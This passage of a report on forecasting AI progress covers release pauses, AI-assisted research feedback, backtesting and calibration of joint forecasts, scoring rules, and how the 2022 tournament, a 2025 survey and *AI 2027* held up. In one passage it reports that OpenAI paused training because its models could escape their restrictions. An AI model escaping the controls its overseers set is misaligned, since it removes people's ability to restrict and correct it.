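Some of the changes may last. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company's new safety requirements slow the pace of model releases. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) rejects stopping AI development but argues for slowing it. Slower growth is therefore more plausible than a complete halt, though neither source gives a rate.

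The pauses also affect the data. OpenAI has held back GPT-6.1 Astra over safety, so the best public score may understate what the company can build. If developers withhold their most capable models for longer than before, the public frontier will advance more slowly even if technical progress doesn't slow. The measurement equation should therefore include an uncertain gap between the best internal model and the best public one.

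The effect of Anthropic's delay will appear in capability scores only when the postponed model would otherwise have come out, so the release of the record-setting Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November doesn't show that the delay had no effect. Outsiders can't check the dates, because, as techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker* points out, Anthropic's own documents are the only source for both the original plan and the delay. The newsletter still argues that Anthropic postponed something, because the company's October share filing told investors of a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there carries legal risk.

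The cause of a pause affects whether compute and capability move together. A funding collapse would probably reduce both. OpenAI paused training because its models had become capable enough to escape their restrictions, so high capability led to less training. If this becomes common, very fast progress will make a pause more likely, and a forecasting model that always pairs high capability with high compute will overstate the chance of both at once.

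### AI-assisted research as a change in coefficients

AI that speeds up AI research would increase the effect of past capability on later growth. A VAR coefficient for this effect would be too low if it were estimated mostly from years when AI contributed little to research.

The effect could start small and grow large. Suppose the ECI now gains 3.5 points a quarter, and each point gained from now on raises quarterly growth by 0.05 points.

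| Years ahead (illustrative) | Gain without feedback | Gain with feedback | Standard deviation from ordinary shocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 15 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 28 | 33 | 5.7 |
| 5 | 70 | 116 | 8.9 |

After two years, the extra gain from the feedback would be smaller than one standard deviation of ordinary shocks, but after five years it would dominate the forecast. A fitted VAR could therefore fail to show the feedback until long after it began.

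The evidence that feedback is becoming important comes mostly from the developers and from tests of what their models can do. Amodei writes that AI can't yet build its own successor but may be able to soon. Kinniment and colleagues at METR report rapid improvement in the capabilities relevant to AI research. The jump by Claude Mythos on Anthropic's own index is further evidence. None of this measures how much faster research has become, and techtrenches.dev treats Amodei's warnings as a familiar sales pitch.

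The published ECI records, however, show no acceleration in the first half of 2026, and the later jump to Claude Fable 5.2's score coincided with the change of method. Feedback may also be weak because research may depend more on compute for experiments than on labour, and further improvements may become harder to find. But the table shows that a year of steady growth is weak evidence against feedback. Growth could also look steady because harder problems are offsetting a real speed-up.

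A forecaster can include feedback by letting the growth rate depend directly on the level of capability, which adds only one coefficient. The prior on that coefficient can cover both zero and values like the one in the table.

Rules on how developers use new models could weaken the feedback. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days. If a new generation took six months and research depended entirely on the newest model, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by 8%, and the proposed law by 33% to 50%. The effect would be smaller if researchers could make progress with the previous model while they waited.

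## Checking whether a joint forecast is calibrated

The standard test of a forecasting model is a backtest, in which the forecaster fits the model to data up to a past date and scores its forecasts of what followed. Backtesting is difficult with AI data because Epoch AI and METR keep re-estimating their past figures and few independent forecasts have outcomes yet. The most common checks also cover one quantity at a time, so they don't test the dependence between quantities.

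### Freezing the data at each past date

A backtest has four steps:

1. Choose the forecast dates, the horizons, the model, its priors and the scores before looking at any results.
2. For each date, collect the data exactly as they stood then. Statisticians call such a snapshot a vintage.
3. Fit the model to the vintage, simulate future paths and save them in full.
4. When the outcomes arrive, compare them with the saved paths.

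Using today's data in step 2 gives the model information that wasn't available on the forecast date. METR's January 2026 revision raised its estimate of GPT-5's time horizon by 55%, or 0.19 OOM. A backtest from August 2025 that uses the revised figure therefore starts nearly three months of progress ahead of any forecast made at the time.

Vintages of the ECI are harder to get. Its framework dates from 2025, so for earlier dates the forecaster has to rebuild the index from the benchmark results that were public at the time. An index rebuilt for 2024 also needs an older anchor model in place of GPT-5. To compare forecasts of the rebuilt index with later scores, the forecaster can fit a straight line to the scores of models that both versions cover and use it to convert one scale to the other.

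Revisions change the outcomes too, so the forecaster has to decide in advance which version to score against. The first published figure is a sensible choice, as long as the forecast includes the error in that figure. Suppose the forecast of true compute has a standard deviation of 0.30 OOM, and the outcome is an outside estimate whose independent error has a standard deviation of 0.20 OOM. The forecast of the estimate should then have a standard deviation of √(0.30² + 0.20²) ≈ 0.36 OOM, because a good forecast of true compute would look overconfident if it were scored against the estimate without this adjustment.

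The backtest should score compute and capability jointly and leave out algorithmic efficiency, which has no published outcome of its own. With a fixed γ, the joint distribution of all three quantities has no density, so some joint scores are undefined.

Hindsight can also influence the choice of statistical model, as it did with Epoch AI's separate trend lines for reasoning models. A forecaster who wants to allow for such changes in trend should write down beforehand what evidence would trigger them.

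### Checking one quantity at a time

Coverage, the simplest check, is the share of outcomes that fall inside the stated intervals. It ignores where in the interval each outcome falls. The probability integral transform (PIT) keeps this information. If F is the cumulative distribution of the forecast and y is the outcome, the PIT is

u = F(y),

which is the outcome's percentile within the forecast. In the effective-compute example, the forecast for three years of compute growth has a mean of 2.1 OOM and a standard deviation of 0.45. An outcome of 2.5 OOM is 0.89 standard deviations above the mean, so u is 0.81. With simulated paths, the forecaster can use the outcome's rank instead, which is one plus the number of simulated values below it.

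If the forecasts are calibrated, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so a histogram of many values of u is roughly flat. Allen, Ziegel and Ginsbourger (2023), in *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts*, explain how to read other shapes. A U-shape means the forecasts are too narrow, a hump means they are too wide, and a slope means they are too high or too low on average.

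A flat histogram doesn't prove that the forecasts are good, since opposite errors can cancel. A model could produce a flat histogram by predicting too much progress in the stagnant year after GPT-4 and too little after the 2024 acceleration. Plotting u against the forecast date would show this pattern.

### Coverage of joint regions

If three 90% intervals are independent, all three contain their outcomes only 0.9³ = 73% of the time. For all three to do so 90% of the time, each interval needs 96.5% coverage, so it must extend 2.11 standard deviations in each direction instead of 1.645.

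A box made from separate intervals is one kind of joint region. For a normal forecast of two quantities with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, the smallest region with 90% probability is the ellipse

(y − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (y − μ) ≤ −2 ln(0.1) = 4.61.

The next table applies these regions and some other checks to the effective-compute example, with a forecast correlation of zero and a true correlation of 0.5.

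| Check (illustrative) | Expected if the forecast is right | Actual result |
|---|---|---|
| 90% interval for compute | 90% | 90% |
| 90% interval for efficiency | 90% | 90% |
| Both intervals hold | 81% | 82% |
| 90% ellipse | 90% | 89% |
| Both outcomes on the same side of their medians | 50% | 67% |
| 90% interval for effective compute | 90% | 82% |
| 90% interval for compute growth minus efficiency growth | 90% | 98% |

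Even the box and the ellipse barely reveal the error. Outcomes in which both quantities are very high or very low fall outside the ellipse more often than they should, but outcomes in which one is high and the other low fall outside it less often than they should, so the two errors nearly cancel.

Checks that separate these directions work better. *Modeling Joint Tail Risk and Dependence for Cryptocurrencies* (2026) uses such a check for losses on Bitcoin and Ethereum. Each currency has probability α of crossing its loss threshold, and the forecast probability that both cross is p. The probability that only Bitcoin crosses is then α − p, as is the probability that only Ethereum does, and the probability that neither crosses is 1 − 2α + p. The forecaster compares these probabilities with the observed frequencies. Placing the thresholds at the medians gives the fifth row of the table.

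The Box ordinate transform tests ellipses of every size by recording what share of the forecast distribution has a lower density than the outcome. *Fair Box ordinate transform for forecasts following a multivariate Gaussian law* (2025) warns that the histogram of these shares can be flat even when the forecast is miscalibrated, and recommends also testing each quantity separately. The paper also finds that an older version, which estimates the forecast's mean and covariance from a few dozen scenarios, rejects even calibrated forecasts. Saving thousands of scenarios largely avoids this.

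### Scoring rules for joint forecasts

A scoring rule gives each forecast a number once the outcome is known. For all the rules below, lower is better. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) calls a rule proper if forecasters get the best expected score by stating their true beliefs, and strictly proper if any other forecast has a worse expected score. Both definitions concern expected scores, so even a strictly proper rule can fail to detect an error in a small sample.

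The logarithmic score is −log f(y), where f is the joint density of the forecast. For a normal forecast with correlation r and errors z₁ and z₂, measured in forecast standard deviations, the part that depends on the errors and the correlation is

½ log(1 − r²) + (z₁² − 2r z₁z₂ + z₂²) / (2(1 − r²)).

In the example, a forecast with the right correlation beats the one with zero correlation by an average of 0.144. The difference varies a lot across outcomes, with a standard deviation of 0.50.

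This score is strictly proper and very sensitive, but it needs a density, which simulated paths alone don't provide. With a Bayesian VAR, the forecaster can get one by averaging the normal densities implied by the posterior draws. A single outcome with almost no forecast probability can also dominate the average score.

The Dawid–Sebastiani score needs only the forecast's mean and covariance matrix:

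log det Σ + (y − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (y − μ).

It is proper but not strictly proper, because forecasts with the same mean and covariance get the same score even if they give very different probabilities to joint extremes.

The energy score works directly with simulated paths:

E‖X − y‖ − ½ E‖X − X′‖.

X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast, and ‖ ‖ is the straight-line distance. For a single quantity, the formula gives the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). The energy score is strictly proper, but it depends on the units of each series. If capability is measured in ECI points and compute in OOM, capability would account for nearly all of the distance, so the forecaster should first divide each series by its typical past variation.

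Pinson and Tastu (2013), in *Discrimination ability of the Energy score*, found that the energy score responds weakly to wrong correlations. If two normal quantities are perfectly correlated, a forecast that treats them as independent has a score at most 7.4% worse than the correct forecast's. If the true correlation is 0.8 and the forecast correlation is 0.4, the difference is under 2%. Applying their method to a true correlation of 0.5 and a forecast correlation of zero gives a difference of 0.9%, assuming equal variances.

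Ziel and Berk (2019), in *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation*, argue that the percentage difference in scores is the wrong measure, since a small difference can still be reliable if it varies little between forecasts. They used the Diebold–Mariano test, which divides the average difference between two forecasts' scores by its standard error. When the true correlation was zero, the energy score detected wrong correlations almost as well as the Dawid–Sebastiani score, which suits normal data. In another simulation, the energy score also distinguished the true distribution from a normal one with the same mean and covariance.

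Their objection is sound, but the comparison of correlations used 512 forecasts. With the energy score, the test statistic was about 4 when the forecast correlation was 0.4. Because the statistic grows with the square root of the number of forecasts, 20 forecasts would give about 0.8, well below the 1.6 needed for significance at the 5% level. In a dissertation on the energy score, Stock found that raising the distances to a power below 1 usually improves detection.

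Scheuerer and Hamill designed the variogram score to be more sensitive to correlation, in *Variogram-Based Proper Scoring Rules for Probabilistic Forecasts of Multivariate Quantities* (2015). It compares the differences between quantities with the differences the forecast implies:

Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ (|yᵢ − yⱼ|^p − E|Xᵢ − Xⱼ|^p)².

The weights wᵢⱼ set the importance of each pair, and p is usually 0.5 or 1. As *Evaluating the Discrimination Ability of Proper Multivariate Scoring Rules* (2021) points out, an error that is the same for all quantities cancels out. A forecast that is one standard deviation too low for both compute and capability, as might happen in an investment boom, would not be penalized for that error. With only two quantities, the score also can't distinguish correlation from spread. The difference between the quantities has a variance of 1 whether both variances are 1 and the correlation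 is 0.5, or both variances are 0.5 and the correlation is zero.

*Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts* (Marcotte, Zantedeschi and colleagues, 2023) measured how often these scores detect various errors from 30 outcomes. Each error was just large enough for the logarithmic score to detect it 80% of the time.

| Error in the forecast | CRPS | Energy | Variogram | Dawid–Sebastiani |
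|---|---|---|---|---|
| Means too high | 77–84% | 83% | 10% | 38% |
| Standard deviations too small | 45–57% | 61% | 78% | 31% |
| Equal correlations between all variables missing | 8–9% | 25% | 24% | 51% |
| Correlations within pairs missing | 8% | 11% | 21% | 38% |

The CRPS result is given as a range because it was calculated in two ways. None of the alternatives to the logarithmic score reliably detects missing correlations. The percentages are averages over problems that mostly have many more than two variables, so results might be better for an AI forecast with only a few. They are still a good reason to use the logarithmic score where a density is available.

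A forecaster can also score a quantity that combines the others, such as effective compute. *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* (2024) explains that a proper rule remains proper when the forecast and outcome are both transformed in the same way. The logarithmic score for effective compute alone is easy to interpret and relevant to users. But scoring it alone reduces the average penalty for assuming zero correlation from 0.144 to 0.044, because the sum discards how the total divides between compute and efficiency.

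### Rank histograms for several quantities

Rank histograms can show what is wrong with a forecast, whereas scores only rank forecasts. To make a histogram, the forecaster first reduces each outcome and each simulated path to a single number. Allen and colleagues show that almost any function can be used for this, so the forecaster can choose one that isolates a particular error. They tested several such functions on simulated forecasts.

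| Number calculated from each path or outcome | Errors it detects | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Average of its ranks on the separate quantities | Bias, wrong correlation | Wrong spread |
| Band depth, or how central it is among the paths | Wrong spread, wrong correlation | Direction of a bias |
| Mean of its components | Bias, and other errors weakly | Most errors in spread and correlation |
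| Variance of its components | Wrong spread, but not separately from correlation | Bias |
| Variogram divided by that variance | Wrong correlation | Bias, wrong spread |

*Assessing the Calibration of High-Dimensional Ensemble Forecasts Using Rank Histograms* (Thorarinsdottir, Scheuerer and Heinz, 2013) proposes the average rank and the band depth. *Copula Calibration* (Ziegel and Gneiting, 2013) offers a related check based on the joint cumulative distribution. This check gives the same result whether compute is expressed in FLOP or log FLOP, unlike the energy score.

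If the components are the logarithms of compute and efficiency, their mean is half the logarithm of effective compute, so ranking outcomes by the mean is the same as ranking them by effective compute. In the example with the wrong correlation, the lowest and highest tenths of this histogram would each contain 15% of outcomes instead of 10%, giving it a U-shape. With only 20 forecasts, though, each of those tenths would contain an average of three outcomes instead of two.

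The measure in the last row of the table fails with only two quantities, because the variogram is then always twice the variance. The forecaster can rank the product of the two standardised errors instead. If the forecast correlation is too low, the observed products will rank too high.

The energy score can also be the number that is ranked. *Score-based calibration testing for multivariate forecast distributions* (Knüppel, Krüger and Pohle, 2022) develops tests based on scores and reports that they detect errors well in simulations. But in the simulations by Allen and colleagues, the energy score gave almost the same histogram shape for every error, so it could show that a forecast was wrong but not which error it had.

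### What 20 forecasts can show

With 20 independent forecasts and correct 90% intervals, five or more misses occur 4% of the time, so five misses is a natural threshold for rejecting the forecast. If true coverage is only 75%, which is badly overconfident, this test would reject the forecast 59% of the time. At the 82% coverage of the effective-compute example, it would do so only 27% of the time.

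Intervals that are too wide are even harder to detect. Correct 90% intervals have a 12% chance of no misses in 20 forecasts, so a perfect record is weak evidence that the intervals are too wide.

Some tests need much less data than others. This table shows approximately how many independent forecasts each test needs for an 80% chance of detecting the wrong correlation in the example, using one-sided tests at the 5% level.

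| Test (illustrative) | Forecasts needed |
|---|---|
| Correlation between the errors in compute and efficiency | 25 |
| Share of outcomes on the same side of their medians | 55 |
| Average logarithmic score, compared with a forecast that has the right correlation | 75 |
| Coverage of the 90% interval for effective compute | 115 |

Correlating the errors needs the fewest forecasts because it uses the sizes of the errors and directly tests the correlation, the only part of the joint forecast that is wrong. Comparing average scores takes three times as many because it has to show that one forecast is better than another, not just that the data are inconsistent with a correlation of zero.

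Running more tests makes a false alarm more likely. With five independent tests at the 5% level, at least one will reject a perfectly calibrated forecast 23% of the time. Repeating one test after every model release until the forecast fails has the same effect.

For repeated checks, Allen and colleagues recommend e-values, which measure evidence against a forecast and remain valid however often the forecaster looks. If there are M simulated paths and the outcome has rank R, the e-value is

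(M + 1) × p(R),

where p(R) is the probability of that rank under an alternative chosen before the outcome arrives. The forecaster multiplies the e-values together and rejects the forecast at the 5% level if the product reaches 20.

The same method works with joint densities. In the example, the forecaster could divide the density under a correlation of 0.5 by the density under zero. If 0.5 is right, the logarithm of the product of these ratios grows by an average of 0.144 per forecast, so it takes about 21 forecasts to reach the required log 20, or 3.0. Simply multiplying the ratios works only if each outcome arrives before the next forecast begins.

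### Overlapping forecasts

AI forecasts whose outcomes are known are rarely independent. One-year forecasts made in consecutive quarters share three of their four quarters, so a surprising release in any of those three affects both. If quarterly shocks are independent, the errors of two forecasts made k quarters apart with a horizon of h quarters have a correlation of 1 − k/h. The next table shows how many independent forecasts would provide as much information as 20 quarterly ones.

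| Horizon (illustrative) | For measuring average error | For counting missed 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 20 | 20 |
| One year | 5.3 | 9.6 |
| Two years | 2.9 | 5.5 |

Even these numbers are too high, because consecutive forecasts also share most of the data used to fit the model. An error in the estimated growth rate therefore persists from one forecast to the next.

The usable AI record is even shorter. If the model is fitted to the first eight of 15 quarters, the remaining seven provide outcomes for seven one-quarter forecasts and four one-year forecasts, but none for two-year forecasts. The four one-year forecasts give about as much information about average error as 1.5 independent ones would.

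Adding more capability measures helps little because their errors are correlated. Scoring several horizons together tests the shape of the whole path, but it gives only one joint score for each forecast date. *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts with scoringRules* (2017) does this for an economic forecast with four horizons.

Overlap also affects the Diebold–Mariano test. As Ziel and Berk note, successive differences between two forecasts' scores are usually correlated, and ignoring positive correlation makes the standard error too small. The test also assumes a large sample and a stable average difference in scores. A break like that of 2024 could make the average difference unstable, since a model that extrapolates recent growth may score better than the other model after the break and worse before it.

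### What recalibration can repair

Recalibration uses past errors to adjust new forecasts. The simplest version divides each past error by its forecast standard deviation, takes the root mean square of the results, and multiplies future standard deviations by that factor. If the factor is 1.3, the forecaster widens every interval by 30%. With 20 independent forecasts, this factor would have a 95% interval from 1.0 to 1.9, and with five, from 0.8 to 3.2. Moving the factor part of the way back towards 1 is sensible because it is so uncertain.

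A more flexible version relabels the percentiles. If 20% of outcomes fell below the forecasts' 10th percentiles, the 10th percentile is relabeled as the 20th. This can correct skewed or biased forecasts, but 20 forecasts provide only about two outcomes for each tenth of the distribution.

Neither version corrects the dependence between quantities if the forecaster applies it to each one separately. In the example, compute and efficiency are already calibrated, so recalibration would change nothing and the interval for effective compute would still cover 82% of outcomes. Widening every distribution by 22% would restore 90% coverage for effective compute, but the intervals for compute and efficiency would then cover 95%.

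The forecaster has to correct the correlation itself, then use a copula to combine it with the separate distributions. If the errors for two quantities have a correlation of 0.5 across twenty independent forecasts, the 95% interval for the true correlation runs from 0.07 to 0.77, so the corrected value should depend partly on a prior. Errors in the separate distributions can also distort the estimated dependence. To prevent this, Ziel and Berk replace each PIT value with (2R − 1)/(2N), where R is its rank among the N values for that quantity.

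A recalibrated forecast needs to be tested on outcomes that weren't used to correct it, but a short record has few to set aside. The correction also assumes that future errors will resemble past ones. If most of the past misses came from the 2024 break, wider intervals would partly allow for another break of that size, but they wouldn't show when to expect it or in which direction.

Corrections fitted to short-horizon forecasts don't carry over to long-horizon ones. A mistaken prior on long-run growth barely affects one-quarter forecasts, so recalibrating on one-quarter errors would leave most of the five-year error that the prior causes.

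## How past AI forecasts have held up

Only a few sets of AI forecasts have enough known outcomes to be scored. The main ones are a tournament held in 2022, a survey taken around the end of 2024, and the *AI 2027* scenario of April 2025. Progress was faster than the tournament's participants expected, but on most measures it was slower than *AI 2027* predicted. The survey's median forecasts were close on some benchmarks and far too low on revenue.

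### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The participants were 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting contests. Most superforecasters qualified by finishing in the top 2% in one year of a US intelligence agency's tournament, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

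By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the results on four AI benchmarks.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
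| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress in all four cases. If these figures are the chances of progress at least that fast, all four results fell within the experts' 90% intervals, and only the Olympiad result fell outside the superforecasters'. The clearest error is therefore in the medians. The ranges may also have been too narrow, but four related outcomes are not enough evidence to tell.

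The participants were too optimistic about some technologies other than AI. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Their forecasts of how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air were at least 30 times the actual amount.

Across all 38 questions, individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend (a random walk with drift). The Institute attributes this partly to questions about rare events that didn't happen and quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still didn't beat the trend rule. This is a good reason to keep that rule as a baseline for AI forecasts.

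The tournament also included questions about algorithmic efficiency and spending on compute. Rose Hadshar and the Institute compared the answers with the inputs to Epoch AI's Direct Approach model.

| Input | Superforecasters | Experts | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | 1.2× to 1.6× | 1.4× to 1.7× | 1.6× to 4.5× |
| Cost of the largest training run | $35 million (2024) | $60 million (2024) | $60 million (2023) |
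| Yearly growth in that cost | 6% to 11% | 6% to 20% | 34% to 91% |

The participants' growth ranges run from the group's median 5th percentile to its median 95th, whereas Epoch AI's are 80% intervals, so the widths of the two sets aren't directly comparable. Hadshar also gives a second version of Epoch AI's efficiency range, equivalent to 2.2× to 5.6× a year.

Part of the gap in efficiency arises because the experts were asked about image classification, while Epoch AI's range also covers language models. Image classification efficiency had improved 44-fold in seven years, or 1.7× a year, which matches the upper end of the experts' range. Some participants thought such a rapid rate would be hard to sustain, and others noticed that nobody was submitting results to the public efficiency leaderboard.

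The spending forecasts are harder to defend. The superforecasters' median forecast for 2024 was below Epoch AI's estimate for 2023. Some teams argued that training costs had stayed near $10 million for several years and that technology companies were cutting budgets.

The experts' combined range for efficiency and spending growth is entirely below Epoch AI's, even though the two efficiency ranges overlap slightly. The upper ends of the experts' ranges add up to 0.31 orders of magnitude a year, while the lower ends of Epoch AI's add up to 0.34.

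The separate forecasts were also a poor guide to what the participants believed about the outcome. With the superforecasters' inputs, the Direct Approach model gives a 53% probability that AI will make the world economy grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. When the Institute asked the superforecasters directly, they said 3.75%. The figures for experts were 65% and 16%. Most participants evidently didn't accept the model's link between compute and economic growth, or hadn't considered it.

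The next wave of tournament questions resolves in 2030.

### AI Digest's survey for 2025

AI Digest, which surveys AI forecasters every year, collected predictions for the end of 2025 from 421 people. The survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). The results below come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, and the last column shows how many of the respondents' 80% intervals contained the outcome.

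| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | Intervals containing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software engineering) | 72% | 88% | 81% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 25% | 60% | 73% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 41% | 77% |
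| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

Overall, about 77% of the 906 intervals contained the outcome, close to the intended 80%. This is weak evidence of good calibration because the intervals cover only seven outcomes. Epoch AI raised the OSWorld result from 66% to 73% after publication, so the share of intervals containing the outcome for that question may be based on the old figure.

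The revenue forecasts missed mainly because the median was too low. Many respondents extrapolated growth of two or three times a year, but revenue grew 4.8-fold. They also started from an outdated figure, because the survey used OpenAI's revenue for August 2024. Even so, tripling the corrected starting figure of $6.4 billion gives only $19 billion.

During the survey, OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3, which raised the best reported score from 2% to 24% on FrontierMath and from 55% to 72% on SWE-bench Verified. After the announcement, the median forecast for FrontierMath moved from about 30% below the eventual result to about 10% above it.

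The respondents expected unusually fast AI progress, and half thought machines would outperform human workers at every task, at lower cost, by 2030. That half forecast higher benchmark scores than the rest but was not significantly more or less accurate. Likewise, the Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy in the tournament and their views on long-term risks. Accuracy over one year is therefore little help in deciding whose long-range forecasts to believe.

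AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes AI Digest's survey for 2026, which covers benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up research. The survey's forecasts can't be fully scored until the year ends.

### Grading AI 2027

The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027* as one detailed path, with single values instead of ranges. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says that its timeline was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when writing began. A single path can turn out too fast or too slow, but its calibration can't be tested without stated probabilities. Lifland's own median for a superhuman coder was 2030, about three years later than in the scenario, so slower progress than in *AI 2027* would not necessarily be surprising under his forecast.

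AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts progress at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, based on these comparisons among others.

| Quantity | *AI 2027* | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18bn | About $20bn |
| Leading company's valuation reaches $500bn | June 2025 | By October 2025 |

The summary figure depends heavily on how the group combined the predictions. Averaging by category gives about 65%, averaging the individual predictions gives 75%, and taking their median gives 84%. Seven of the 15 predictions concern compute, which was mostly on pace.

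How accurate a forecast looks also depends on which version of the forecast and which outcome figure are compared. METR's 80% horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the group's April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the line in the published graph, which contained an error. For SWE-bench, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) credited Claude Opus 4.1 with 80% instead of 74.5%. A rise from the starting score of 72% to 80% is 62% of the predicted gain, while a rise to 74.5% is only 19%.

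Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) raised the estimate to between 70% and 90% in their August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They had dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions and the late-2025 compute predictions, so the increase doesn't show that progress sped up. Their biggest error was predicting much more public attention to AI than the polls showed. They had also lowered their estimate of how much AI was already speeding up research in early 2025, which makes later progress on that measure look further behind the scenario.

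### Disagreement at the end of 2026

In November 2026, new evidence suggested that AI was speeding up research faster than the scenario predicted. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that its AI development was moving very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. METR's range is about 1.3× to 3×.

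In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that this acceleration, if real, is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They now think an AI that outperforms the best human research teams will probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Before the report, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given even odds of this happening before 2029.

Other forecasters had also expected less. Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of 1.15× to 1.3× for the year. That range barely touches METR's, so if METR is right, his range was too narrow as well as too low. But METR's figure is an estimate, and Anthropic redacted the most important evidence behind it, so it shouldn't yet count as a resolved outcome.

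Naam argues the opposite in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using OpenAI's data on its own research work. The length of task that AI could complete at 80% reliability grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than *AI 2027* or extrapolations of METR's time horizons had implied. Naam attributes the gap to real work being messier than benchmark tasks.

METR studied test scores at Anthropic and Naam studied practical work at OpenAI, so their findings don't directly contradict each other. Forecasters could underestimate the next benchmark score while overestimating what it means for a working researcher.

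Another disputed example comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, which asked when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting accuracy. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports median answers of 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. In July 2026 the Institute announced that AI had reached parity with superforecasters. If that holds up, even the earliest median may prove too late, though matching superforecasters is easier than beating them.

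Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, disputes the claim of parity for questions taken from prediction markets. The AI systems received the market price with each question, and none reliably improved on it. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* also rejects the claim, though the company sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the answer.

### How many independent tests there have been

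The three scored sets contain 29 AI outcomes: four from the tournament, ten from the survey (including three risk ratings that OpenAI assigned to its own models) and 15 from *AI 2027*. The survey and *AI 2027* both include SWE-bench Verified and AI revenue. Many of the other outcomes also have common causes. If, for illustration, errors on the survey's five benchmarks had a pairwise correlation of 0.7, the five would provide about as much information on average error as 1.3 independent benchmarks (5/(1 + 4 × 0.7)).

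By a reasonable count, there are about five separate tests of past AI forecasts: the general improvement of language models after 2022, the extra gains from reasoning models, AI revenue, investment in compute, and public concern. Only the first two measure capability, and none directly measures the algorithmic efficiency of frontier models.

The tournament shows how much dependence between outcomes matters. If the superforecasters' four probabilities were one person's forecast and the outcomes were independent, the chance of all four would be about 1 in 32,000, and the forecast would be almost impossible to defend. If the outcomes were as dependent as possible, the chance would be 2.3%, the probability of the least likely outcome. For the experts, the equivalent figures are 0.2% and 8.6%. The published probabilities don't show which case is closer to what the forecasters believed, so the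 same four misses could reflect a very bad forecast or moderately bad luck.

### Whether the errors had the same sign

| Forecasters | Compute | Algorithmic efficiency | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament, 2022 | Spending too low, compared with Epoch AI's estimate | Low compared with estimates for language models | Too low |
| AI Digest survey | Not asked | Not asked | Mixed |
| *AI 2027* | Mostly on pace | Not graded separately | Mixed, but mostly too fast |

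The tournament's forecasts all erred in the same direction, as did the compute and algorithm forecasts from Davidson's takeoff model. But the tournament tested one group of forecasters during one investment boom, and its efficiency forecast was about images.

If compute grew as predicted while benchmark scores lagged, *AI 2027* must have overestimated either efficiency growth or the effect of compute on those scores. However, its forecasters think that no company had trained a model on substantially more compute than GPT-4.5 by early 2026, whereas the scenario had the leading company using 10²⁷ FLOP by late 2025 and preparing for runs ten times larger. A smaller training run than predicted could explain the shortfall in scores without any error about efficiency, but the developers haven't published the figures needed to check this.

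Ajeya Cotra, who came third in AI Digest's survey, writes on Planned Obsolescence that her benchmark forecasts were somewhat too high but her revenue forecast was much too low.

Comparing many respondents' errors can't show whether compute and capability are related. All forecasts on a question are compared with the same outcome, so the correlation between respondents' errors on two questions equals the correlation between their forecasts. That correlation measures only whether people who are optimistic about compute are also optimistic about capability.

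### What conditional questions would add

The tournament collected five percentiles for each quantity, and AI Digest collected 80% intervals. Nobody can test joint calibration with these marginal forecasts, because the participants never said how they thought the quantities depended on each other.

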